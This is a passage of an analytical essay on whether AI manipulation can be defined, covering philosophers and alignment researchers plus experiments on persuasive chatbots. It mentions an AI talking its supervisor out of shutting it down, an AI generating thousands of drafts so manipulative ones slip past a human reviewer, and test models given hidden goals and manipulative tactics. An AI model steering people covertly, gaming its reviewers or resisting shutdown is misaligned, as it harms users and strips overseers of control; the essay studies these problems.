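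Carlsmith notices a resemblance between the conditioners and the programmers who would set up coherent extrapolated volition, but he rejects Lewis's conclusion. Someone with the power to make herself love cruelty can decline to use it because she loves joy and cruelty would destroy it. She is judging her love of joy by that same love, and Carlsmith sees no confusion in that. People who don't believe in an objective moral law already have to choose this way.

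Carlsmith also thinks Lewis confuses altering a person with deciding who will exist. Reprogramming Alice to love joy instead of paperclips overrides what she wants, but creating Bob, who loves joy, in her place overrides nothing that Bob wants. Bob isn't a slave just because somebody foresaw and intended his choices, since he still reasons and acts on what he cares about, as he would if chance had produced him. This argument weakens Lewis's claim that any generation that shapes its successors must enslave them, though Carlsmith says that the people who shape future values could still do so tyrannically. The argument does not help much with an AI that talks to people who already exist.

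Carlsmith argues that some people do not yet have a point of view from which to endorse anything, which is a problem for the hope of avoiding tyranny by influencing people only in ways they would endorse. A parent teaching a small child to share might wonder whether the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated selfishness, and would despise the lesson on reflection. But there may be no fact about what the child is at heart. Carlsmith describes a young child as something between a lump of clay and a finished agent, so the parents must partly create the person the child becomes. Adults are partly clay too, and they shape one another through friendship, love, art and argument.

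Idealised endorsement cannot tell an AI tutor which values to teach a child, because the teaching shapes what the child will later endorse. A child who grows up with generous people will probably approve of generosity on reflection, and a child who grows up with followers of Ayn Rand may approve of selfishness. Parents face the same problem, but there are millions of them and they disagree, so no single view of life shapes a whole generation. One AI that tutored most of a country's children would come much closer to having the power that Lewis feared.

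### Who decides what is good

An AI could rely on a view of what is good for people instead of asking what they would endorse. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues against treating preferences as the final standard, because they may express racism, rest on false information, or be adapted to oppressive conditions. He holds that a good life consists mainly in engaging successfully with valuable pursuits, which include friendship, understanding, achievement and play. A government that put a happiness drug in the water supply could satisfy people without giving them good lives, because they would have done nothing themselves. On a theory like this, an AI that manipulated someone into a worthwhile career might spoil part of what made the career worthwhile.

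Liberals object that any theory of what is good for people gives an AI permission to steer them. Suppose a young woman asks an AI to help her decide whether to enter a convent. An AI whose theory ranks family life above a life of prayer has a reason to dwell on the loneliness of some nuns, while one whose theory is Catholic has a reason to dwell on their contentment. Either AI can do this without saying anything false, and will regard its influence as good for her. The boundary norm was supposed to let people with different religions live side by side, but here an AI is using its own view of religion to decide how a woman should live.

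A more accurate theory would not fully answer this objection. The woman has to live with the decision, and she cannot check the AI's theory any more easily than she can settle whether God exists. An aunt who disapproves of convents influences a few relatives, who also hear from other people, but an AI that gave the same slanted advice to every woman considering joining one could empty the convents within a generation without forcing anyone to leave.

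Ideal reflection is open to the same objection, although it is meant to use only the woman's own values. Somebody has to specify the conditions in which her ideal self reflects. She may well reach a different conclusion if she spends the time in prayer than if she spends it with psychologists who treat religious feeling as a bias, so deciding which of these counts as good reflection already means taking a side.

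In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls looked for principles that people could accept despite such disagreement. As Tasioulas summarises the argument, reasonable people disagree so widely about ethical truth that no one may use beliefs about it as premises in political justification. Rawls was writing about politics, and people don't expect an aunt giving private advice about convents to be neutral. But an AI that advises much of a country has something like the reach of a public institution. A follower of Rawls could ask its developers to justify its rules on honesty and disclosure in terms that both a nun and an atheist could accept, and not to have it rank their ways of life.

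Tasioulas notes a standard reply to Rawls that we cannot avoid taking a stand on ethical truth, because what respect we owe to people who reasonably disagree with us is itself an ethical question. The reply is correct, but some stands are still more controversial than others. Even though the nun and the atheist disagree about God, they can agree that an adviser should not trick either of them.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy, or directing one's own life, is part of living well, and not merely a fair arrangement between people who want different things. An AI that followed Raz would have a reason not to manipulate the young woman even into the right choice, since a vocation she was manipulated into would be worth less to her. But Raz also thinks that autonomy is valuable when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, so the AI would still need a view on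 whether convents are worthwhile. The woman may also reject his premise if the vow of obedience is part of what draws her to the convent.

If the woman always defers to her parents, an AI that followed Raz in valuing autonomy as a good would have a reason to encourage her to think for herself, whether or not she had asked. An AI following principles of the kind Rawls sought would have no such reason, although it would answer honestly if she asked whether she was too obedient. This counts in Rawls's favour for a boundary norm, since encouraging independence in someone who does not want it is also meddling.

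Tasioulas's own theory would justify less meddling than it may first appear to. He thinks that many values cannot be ranked on a single scale, so someone choosing between teaching and surgery may have good options but no best one. An AI that accepted this might judge the convent and medical school to be both good choices, and so have no reason to steer her towards either. It would still steer people away from whatever it considered worthless, and people disagree about what is worthless too.

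### Understanding, deferring and promoting

The argument that an AI needs human values before it can respect boundaries conflates three different abilities or aims. An AI *understands* human values if it can predict what people care about and what they would resent. It *defers* to them if it lets people decide matters that are theirs to decide. It *promotes* them if it acts to make the world better by the standard of those values. A successful con artist understands his victim's values well but does not defer to them. A court interpreter must understand what both parties mean and care about, and defers to them about what to say, but does not promote either party's case.

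An AI needs a fair amount of understanding to follow a boundary norm for speech. It has to recognise that a voter who asks a neutral question expects to hear both sides, and that a user who says goodnight wants to end the conversation. Supporters of value alignment are right about this, and Carlsmith had already conceded that the norm is no "neutral arbiter". But the AI can know these things without deciding whether trams or late nights are good for people.

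The norm consists largely of deference, which can be difficult. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. The AI can defer to Alice's earlier request or her present one. It could also ask her in advance how to handle a change of mind, perhaps by making her wait an hour. In another version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned to soothe her worries about her health because she is easier to satisfy when she is content. If it then defers to her, it is deferring to a judgement that it shaped for its own purposes. Genuine deference therefore requires an AI not to influence people's judgement in order to change what they will allow.

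The norm does not require an AI to promote anyone's values, and doing so can put boundaries at risk. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that aligning an AI to what its user will value in future gives it "almost unlimited leeway to force you into that outcome". Promoting values the person already holds can also go wrong. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. His AI could supply the motivation he lacks, but becoming a poet would make him hate it and lose the ambition. An AI that promoted his original ambition would still keep urging him to write, and he would score each further step at −10.

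Byrnes thinks a useful AI must have some goals for the world, so he worries about whether its respect for norms will hold. That is a reason to expect promotion in practice, but it does not make promotion part of respecting boundaries. The exception is people whose values are still forming. An AI tutor cannot defer to convictions that a six-year-old does not yet have. It can defer to the child's parents, who will then be promoting their own view of a good life, or it can promote a view that its developers chose. If it leaves the child alone, the child's values will depend on whoever else is nearby, so that is not neutral either.

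### The four cases

The restaurant owner would almost certainly want to know about her rent if she thought about it properly, and most people would think it kind to warn her. Deferring to her and promoting her good lead to different behavior if she hears the figures and decides to go ahead. An AI that defers to her will help with the plan, while one that promotes her good, and is convinced that the restaurant will ruin her, has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

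The test of ideal reflection gives a strange result for the voter. If the evidence about the tram is evenly balanced, giving him only eight favourable facts pushes him away from what he would conclude with all of it, so it counts as manipulation. But if the AI correctly predicts that he would support the tram after hearing everything, because he cares a great deal about clean air, giving him the same eight facts counts as counsel, even though he asked a neutral question and heard only one side. An AI that had learned ordinary human judgement would do better, since most people would resent the omission even if they agreed with the conclusion.

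A tired man would be unlikely to endorse the companion app's guilt trip on reflection, and most people today would call it a bad way to treat him, but neither fact protects him for long. After a year of guilt trips, he may sincerely say he is glad the app makes him stay. If developers then retrain the app on the judgements of users like him, it will learn that guilt is acceptable. His views from before he installed the app are better evidence, although it would be unfair to hold him to them forever if he has made a friend he values.

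Suppose the listener in the inheritance debate would reach a definite answer on reflection. Under this test, an AI that argues him into that answer counsels him, and an equally honest AI that argues him into the opposite answer manipulates him. But reflecting on family loyalty and equal opportunity may not lead him to a definite answer. Then neither conclusion is closer to his ideal judgement, and the test places no limit on an AI that could persuade a whole country of either one. People might still condemn such an AI, unless it had first persuaded them that there was nothing wrong with being so easy to persuade.

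## The view that manipulation has no definition an AI could use

The tests so far are attempts to define the difference between guidance and manipulation, on the assumption that there really is one. Byrnes suspects that nobody can define it well enough to build it into an AI. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for what the AI researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition exact enough to hold up even when a powerful AI searches for ways around it. He currently guesses that manipulation has no True Name, or none that would help engineers, and that the same is true of empowerment, obedience and corrigibility. He bases this partly on a theory of how people think about free will and partly on a review of the definitions that other researchers have proposed.

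### Tracing an act back to a free will

Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People will say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. Byrnes thinks they reach this verdict by tracing the causes of the act back until they reach somebody's free will, which here is Bob's. They assign blame the same way. If Bob had tricked Ahmed into unknowingly robbing a bank, much of the guilt would be Bob's. The same habit explains why an AI that talks its supervisor out of shutting it down seems as disobedient as one that disables the off switch.

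The search for causes has to stop somewhere, so people picture a free will as something that has no causes of its own. Byrnes explains this psychologically. People often treat their feelings as properties of the things that provoke them, so a dirty nappy seems disgusting in itself. When an animal or a person surprises them, they likewise treat the surprise as a property of the creature, a kind of inner liveliness. If its movements are surprising but the result is not, they say it wants the result. Someone watching a woman drink coffee cannot predict exactly how her hand will move, but can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. People apply the same idea to themselves and come to believe in a self that starts its own actions. When something outside that self explains what they want, they feel less free. A man who learns that his empty stomach is releasing ghrelin, a hormone that makes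 him want lunch, may feel slightly like a puppet.

Byrnes thinks nothing in the world matches this picture. Even a person's deepest desires have causes in biology, circumstances and what other people have said. If the causes of pressing the button can be traced back past Ahmed's will, they can also be traced back past Bob's, and tracing them does not reveal a point where the act really began. Byrnes adds that the picture belongs partly to mainstream Western culture. He does not know the alternatives well, but doubts they would help with his problem.

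He points out that people often call the same act "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't, which fits this theory. A desire that someone is glad to have seems to come from their own will, while an unwelcome one seems like an urge from outside. Suppose a friend talks a man into leaving his job. If the man is happy with his new ambition, he will say that his friend helped him see what he wanted, but if he comes to dislike it, he will say that his friend put it there. Persuaders also choose the kinder word. Byrnes gives the example of the self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which uses "influence" in its title rather than "manipulate".

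The two words may still mark a real difference. People also call a colleague "firm" or "stubborn" depending on whether they agree with her, but someone who ignores overwhelming evidence is stubborn no matter who describes him. Approval may affect which word people choose even if the word means more than that.

### When the AI understands people better

Byrnes's theory matters for AI because he expects a very capable system to end up with accurate beliefs, including beliefs about people. He suspects that an AI will increasingly see people the way a programmer sees a web page, as systems that respond predictably to what it does. A programmer does not wonder whether the page is expressing its true self. If an AI saw people this way, a rule against overriding someone's free will would have little influence on its plans.

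He considers the hopeful reply that people manage well enough with mistaken intuitions. The moon seems to follow everyone who walks at night, including NASA's engineers, but this does no harm because the engineers calculate its path with a different model. But if an AI also plans with its accurate model instead of the intuitive one, it abandons the only model in which a rule about manipulation made sense. Or it might keep the intuitive concept and use it as human persuaders do, sincerely classing whatever it wants to say as counsel.

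Byrnes has also considered building an AI that is bad at manipulating people, much as a brilliant engineer can be socially clueless, but he expects that a competent enough system would eventually work out how people respond.

### A penalty for changing anyone's mind

The researcher Max Harms admits that he cannot formally separate counsel from manipulation. In 2024 he suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for both. The AI would compare what a person values with what they would have valued if it had done nothing (the silent baseline), and lose points for any difference.

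The restaurant owner shows what goes wrong if the penalty covers everything she wants. Let a number from 0 to 1 stand for how strongly she supports her own plan. If the AI says nothing, her support stays at 0.8. If it truthfully warns her about the rent, her support falls to 0.3. Suppose that a lie, that the council is about to close the street for two years, would also bring it down to 0.3. The penalties are

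- for the true warning, |0.3 − 0.8| = 0.5
- for the lie, |0.3 − 0.8| = 0.5
- for saying nothing, |0.8 − 0.8| = 0

An AI whose only goal was to avoid this penalty would keep quiet and let her spend her savings. Harms conceded that the penalty would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought Harms had still understated the problem, because learning ordinary facts changes what people want.

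The baseline also includes other people's influence. Suppose the landlord's agent has been flattering the owner, and her support is 0.8 when it would otherwise be 0.3. If the AI points out the flattery and her support returns to 0.3, the AI again loses 0.5, because her support would have stayed at 0.8 if the AI had said nothing. A penalty meant to prevent manipulation would therefore discourage the AI from exposing manipulation by others.

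Harms replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that he wanted to protect people's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, and not their plans. On a recent drive, he had taken a detour after learning that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his route but not what he was trying to achieve. Under his proposal, an AI could tell him that a shop was closed, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his objection, but he still has no idea how to give a brain-like AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

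Harms's correction allows the warning about the rent, at least if the owner wants a restaurant mainly as a way to make a living. But the lie about the street doesn't change her terminal values either, so both penalties fall from 0.5 to 0. The AI needs a separate rule of honesty to distinguish the lie from the warning. Another commenter proposes roughly that combination, in which an AI could change people's predictions by telling them the truth but would need explicit consent before changing their preferences. The commenter would probably agree to let an agent make them enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first.

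The pig example remains a problem for this rule. A man who hears true facts about how farmers keep pigs may learn that his bacon involves more suffering than he supposed, which corrects a prediction. The same facts may also make him start to care about pigs, which changes a preference. Harms accepts this consequence of his view and says he is worried about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. Some people would reasonably object that the rule protects indifference as much as considered values.

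### Limits on impact

Changing what somebody wants usually has large effects later on, so an AI that kept all its effects small might avoid manipulation without recognising it. Byrnes objects that good advice also has large effects. A limit on impact would often restrict the most useful truths the most. It could stop an AI from warning a mayor that a dam is about to burst, because the warning may empty a whole town, but allow it to lie to him about a restaurant, because the lie may change only where he has dinner.

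Attainable utility preservation, a well-known version of this idea, penalises an AI for actions that change how well it could achieve various other goals. Byrnes objects that the method assumes agents freely choose what they do, an assumption he rejects. This objection seems hasty, because a chess program can compare moves it will never make, and nobody thinks it needs an uncaused will to do so. His first objection is stronger, because even a perfectly clear measure of impact would not distinguish the mayor's warning from an equally influential lie.

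In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes low impact one of five separate objectives for an AI: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. He weights them so that success at a lower-ranked objective cannot make up for failure at a higher one. He offers proofs that the result is corrigible in the off-switch game, a simplified model of an AI that can either let a person shut it down or prevent this. Because truthfulness is a separate objective, such an AI would have a reason not to lie about the street even if the lie and the warning had the same effect. But the eight true facts in favour of the tram would satisfy that objective unless it also covers what the AI leaves out.

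### Agency as unpredictable means

The coffee drinker example suggests another approach. The researcher Abram Demski, following earlier work by Yudkowsky, uses the term "Vingean agency" for cases where an observer can predict the result of something's behaviour better than the steps it will take. Agency then depends partly on what the observer does not know. Byrnes allows that the concept can still be scientific despite this. Temperature also depends on ignorance, since an observer who could follow every particle in a gas would have no use for it.

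He thinks the definition fails for another reason: it depends on how resourcefully a person pursues an aim, regardless of where the aim came from. Suppose an AI brainwashes a woman into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and she then thinks of a plan so clever that nobody can follow it. She is still a Vingean agent, because her steps are hard to predict and her aim is obvious, even though the AI gave her that aim.

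A commenter who defends this approach tries to repair it with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle about trusting one's future opinions. A chess novice cannot guess a grandmaster's next move, but she would copy it if she were playing the same position. People can trust their own later opinions in much the same way, before they know what those opinions will be. They make exceptions for times when they will be drunk or will have forgotten something, such as what they had for lunch. The commenter calls a change of mind legitimate if it comes from a process that the person would trust in this way.

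This gives a clear answer about the AI that can argue almost anyone into either side of the inheritance question. A listener who knows beforehand that he will leave with whichever opinion somebody assigned the AI to defend has no reason to trust that opinion more than his present one. Byrnes agrees that "legitimate" is a helpful word, probably better than "not manipulative", but he thinks it stands for a complicated set of wishes about how to learn from an AI, and so is not a True Name. The commenter also expects the full account of legitimacy to be about as complex as human values.

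### Teachers who care what people learn

Byrnes sees more merit in the proposal that an AI should give people relevant information without trying to influence what they end up wanting. Such an AI might change the voter's mind about the tram, but it would not have chosen its words to do so. The proposal fits the ordinary idea that a decision should come from the person who makes it. It also explains what is wrong with a companion app whose developers chose its goodbye messages to keep people online.

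Byrnes rejects the proposal because he does not think an indifferent AI could teach. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover surprising truths, especially about how to make AI safe, and explain them to people. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and tries different explanations until the pupil understands. An AI that did this would choose its words for their effect on someone's beliefs, and beliefs are hard to separate from desires. Byrnes would like the AI to resemble a "disagreeable nerd" who keeps trying to correct people's misunderstandings. He expects an AI that did not care whether anyone understood to give useless or incomprehensible explanations.

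One commenter replies that an AI could care whether a listener understands an argument without caring whether he accepts its conclusion. It would explain a powerful argument until he fully understood it, then stop, even if he dismissed it because of some prior conviction. A biology teacher can do something similar with a creationist pupil by checking that the pupil can explain the evidence for evolution correctly and letting him decide what to believe.

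Helping someone understand an argument sometimes requires getting them to accept its conclusion. A pupil who claims to follow every step of a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but denies the conclusion, has not understood the proof. The teacher therefore has to aim for the pupil to accept it, and few people would object. In the inheritance debate, a listener can understand the cases for family loyalty and for equal opportunity and still reject either. An AI that aimed only at understanding would therefore have the most freedom to teach where an argument settles the matter, and would have to leave the decision to the listener where people weigh values differently. This answers much of Byrnes's objection, though the AI would still influence people by choosing which arguments to teach.

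The AI could also be wrong, and its good intentions would not protect people from its mistakes. Another commenter points out that a well-meaning conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and feels no different from a teacher who is right.

Another proposed test is whether the outcome depends on the listener. If an AI is set on a particular conclusion, one can predict where the conversation will end without knowing anything about the person, whereas the outcome of honest advice should vary with the person's values. The inheritance AI clearly fails this test when it brings nearly everyone to its assigned side. But a good mathematics teacher also brings nearly everyone to the same conclusion, so the test needs an exception for questions on which well-informed people would agree anyway. The commenter who suggests the test recognises that good advice will sometimes make people converge.

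### Wentworth's parts of a mind

Wentworth has a more general reason to think that a True Name exists. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he describes general intelligence as breaking a problem into smaller ones and handing each to a part of the mind, which can break it down further. A part could often do its own job better by taking over the other parts, but if they all did this, the mind would never finish anything complicated. He infers that any general reasoner must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and he guesses that very different reasoners would arrive at the same one. He calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it gives a reason to expect a solution but no way to identify it.

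Byrnes answers with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet wool sweater. He says the mind has no separate part that works only on drying the sweater. Such a part might choose the dryer's highest heat, notice that this will ruin the sweater, and delete the goal of looking nice. Byrnes compares planning to looking at a large painting, where the eyes can focus on only one patch at a time but the viewer still interprets that patch in light of the rest. In the same way, the wish to look nice stays in the background and counts against any plan that would conflict with it.

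Wentworth thinks this describes people as more focused than they are. In his version, drying the sweater takes up attention that the larger goal needs, and he says people really do become absorbed in a task and forget what it was for. Byrnes agrees that this happens, but adds that people later notice they have missed their real goal and learn from it. For AI, he draws only the familiar lesson that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from the times it goes against them.

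Another participant argues that Wentworth's puzzle remains even if the mind has no separate parts. A man who needs to buy food may tie a string around his finger as a reminder, but he does not consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier and buy more. People constantly influence their own later behaviour but rarely think of doing it by sabotage, and explaining why might help engineers.

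Even so, a rule that keeps each part of a mind in its place might not carry over to conversations between an AI and a person, because it may depend on a purpose that is already settled. The person with the sweater wants to look nice, and that larger goal shows which interference is harmful, such as drying the sweater too hot. The young woman who asks an AI about entering a convent has not yet decided what her larger goal is.

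Byrnes makes a similar objection to Jacob Cannell, who hoped that an AI would learn to protect its own power to act and then extend the idea to people. An AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to avoid being manipulated, since there will be fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them. But people are often still finding out what they want, and when they object to manipulation, they object partly to how somebody has interfered with that process. Cannell replied that empowering people is not the same as never manipulating them, and that parents face the same trade-off with their children.

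Another comment in the thread comes closer to a criterion, which is whether a reasoner would remove a vulnerability if it could. A reasoner that found that certain strange strings of text could control it would change itself so that they stopped working, but it would keep its ability to respond to evidence, because it needs that ability. After enough of these repairs, attempts to influence it would have to look like ordinary argument. By this standard, the woman's compulsion to check the stove is a weakness, since she would presumably be glad to lose it. But many people would keep their tendency to stay when a friend sounds hurt, even knowing that a companion app can exploit it. The criterion therefore works better for faults nobody values than for traits like this one, which make people kind but also easy to take advantage of.

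### Choices that have causes

Many philosophers reject the first step of Byrnes's argument. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even though it has causes, provided they are the right kind. One commenter on Byrnes's post says that people act most freely when their own psychology is the main explanation for what they do, rather than their surroundings or someone else's scheme. On this view, the lie about the button is still manipulation because Ahmed acted on a false belief that Bob gave him for Bob's own purposes. This is true even if both men's wills have causes.

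Carlsmith contrasts reprogramming Alice, who loved paperclips, with creating Bob to love joy. The cases differ because Alice already had values that the reprogramming went against. The difference can't be that her will was uncaused, because her love of paperclips had causes too.

Byrnes's claim that a better model of people makes their agency less coherent also resembles a claim by Lewis, who wrote that if man chooses to treat himself as raw material, "raw material he will be". Carlsmith counts this idea among the more obscure parts of Lewis's book and thinks that its confusions affect much of the rest. A person does not stop being an agent when someone learns to predict her. An accurate model should even make some of the relevant differences easier to see. It would predict that a driver will take another route if the road is closed, and that a compulsive hand-washer will go on washing when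 her hands are clean. An AI with such a model could tell which of them was responding to reasons, even though both were predictable. It might still not care about the difference, and Byrnes has good grounds to worry about that.

Byrnes concedes that a muddled everyday idea can overlap with a well-defined one, and thinks it pointless to argue about whether the two are really the same. He still believes that ideas about free will affect how people talk about manipulation, even in examples that do not mention free will. But his concession makes his theory of free will less important to his conclusion. If somebody found a good definition, the confused origins of the everyday concept would not count against it, so his case rests mainly on the failure of the definitions he has reviewed.

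Compatibilism does not supply the missing definition. Compatibilists can explain why reprogramming Alice is wrong, because she had definite wants that the reprogramming overrode. Afterwards she loves joy as sincerely as Bob does, so we can identify the wrong only by comparing her with her earlier self. Someone who has not made up her mind has no such earlier wants for an adviser to override. Compatibilists can say that the woman deciding whether to enter a convent will choose freely if she chooses for her own reasons, but the AI may help determine which reasons she comes to hold.

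### Following a vague rule

People use vague concepts to guide conduct all the time. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs separate a bald man from a balding one, but there are clear cases of both. Manipulation has clear cases too, including Bob's lie about the button. Some commenters on Byrnes's post think this is enough. One agrees that the problem has no exact solution but expects humans to use their judgement to draw the line well enough for people to be happy with the result.

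Whether it is enough depends on how hard the AI looks for exceptions. Suppose that one in 100 of the sales messages an AI drafts is manipulative, and that a reviewer fails to notice one in 100 of those. If the AI writes a single draft and submits it, the chance that a manipulative message gets through is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that it writes 10,000 drafts, submits them all, and sends whichever approved message is likeliest to make the sale. About 100 of them will be manipulative. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

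1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If manipulative messages sell best, the AI will send one about 63% of the time. The reviewer makes mistakes no more often than before, but the AI now selects for them.

This is why Byrnes wants a True Name rather than ordinary usage. He has in mind an AI that has strong goals of its own and can search for whatever its rules fail to exclude. He deliberately says nothing about large language models, which may or may not come to behave like that. A vague ban on manipulation would be weak protection against such an AI if it were the only safeguard. The same ban could work well for an AI that wasn't trying to get round it, just as most people keep promises without a precise theory of what counts as breaking one.

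A developer who reads a companion app's goodbye messages can see that "I'll be alone all night" should be cut, even if philosophers never agree on why. The developer's judgement becomes much less reliable if the software generates thousands of goodbyes and, from those the developer approves, keeps the ones that make the most people stay.

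## What experiments on persuasive AI show

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change a listener's opinion most. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. Selecting replies only for persuasiveness made open-source chatbots more persuasive by 2.3 percentage points on average, but it also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points.

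If AI persuades mainly through falsehoods, or through tactics such as guilt trips, procedural rules that forbid these will remove most of its persuasive power. If it would be nearly as persuasive without them, anyone worried about the power itself will need another kind of rule. Experiments can help settle which is true, though they cannot show whether a particular influence wrongs anybody.

### Facts and falsehoods

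The scoring model was part of a larger project in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked about politics with one of 19 AI models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

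Many of these claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Another AI model did most of the checking, but its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model producing a long list of facts runs out of accurate ones and adds false ones.

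A rough calculation suggests how much persuasive power an honest chatbot would keep. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, which is about 6.6 false claims. If each claim is worth 0.3 points, removing the false ones would leave an effect of

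15.9 − 6.6 × 0.3 ≈ 13.9 points.

The link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. But even with a rule against falsehood, such a chatbot would probably stay well above 9.4 points, the average for all the versions the researchers tested.

A stricter honesty rule that also forbids misleading selections of facts might make more difference. The fact-checkers judged whether each claim was true and did not consider what the model had left out, so the AI that gave the voter eight true facts in favour of the tram would have had a perfect score. Every model in the experiment argued for one side. Without balanced answers for comparison, we cannot tell how much persuasive power depends on one-sidedness.

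### Tactics and success

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined faults other than falsehood. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of food supplements. Some talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

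The researchers listed eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, and maligning people on the other side. They used another AI model to look for these tactics in the conversations about policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model that was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model that wasn't.

Using more tactics did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy conversations, both models changed opinions more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the investment task, the model instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their beliefs or getting them to stake money. It did reverse more beliefs about food supplements. The researchers concluded that counting tactics cannot replace measuring influence.

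They also compared individual tactics. In these conversations, people tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it maligned others. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The model may also have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the tactic and its apparent failure.

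Experiments on everyday advice had similar results. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In four of the experiment's six versions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user depend on it. The researchers then ran existing manipulation detectors on the conversations. Only one of the detectors' scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved, and that correlation was only 0.14. Shen and colleagues also cite Sabour and colleagues, who found that an AI with just a hidden goal steered people's decisions nearly as well as one that also had explicit psychological strategies.

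A ban on manipulative tactics could still be justified, because a guilt trip may wrong someone even when it fails. But such a ban would do little to stop an AI with a hidden goal from steering people. A rule requiring an AI to disclose its goal would apply more directly, since both of Google DeepMind's models concealed their goals. No group in that experiment talked with a model that disclosed its goal, so it is unclear how much disclosure would have helped.

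Tactics may matter somewhat more when an AI tries to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions or give money to the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Facts about the issue were the best way to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and requests for gradually larger commitments, raised it by 23.7 points, so facts alone had about two thirds of that effect.

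The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, which is a problem for the many studies that measure only opinions. However, one experiment compared 15 versions of the conversation and the other compared eight, too few to rule out a moderate relationship between changes in opinion and signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI can therefore get people to act on a cause without changing their opinion of it, which matters for a norm that protects what people agree to as well as what they believe.

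### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The inheritance debate example assumed an AI with superhuman persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how close present systems come to this. They ran four experiments in which 6,923 participants exchanged text messages with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The AI models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

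In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. The table gives the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
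| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching then let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Even so, the most persuasive debater moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

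The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Unlike the imagined AI in the inheritance debate, the AI in this experiment did not give its listeners time to check every step. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and 37 claims in that time is one every 23 seconds. Few people could check claims at that rate. The slower AI came closer to meeting the condition, but it lost its advantage over people. It was also less informative, since participants rated both how much they learned and how strong its arguments were about 12 points lower.

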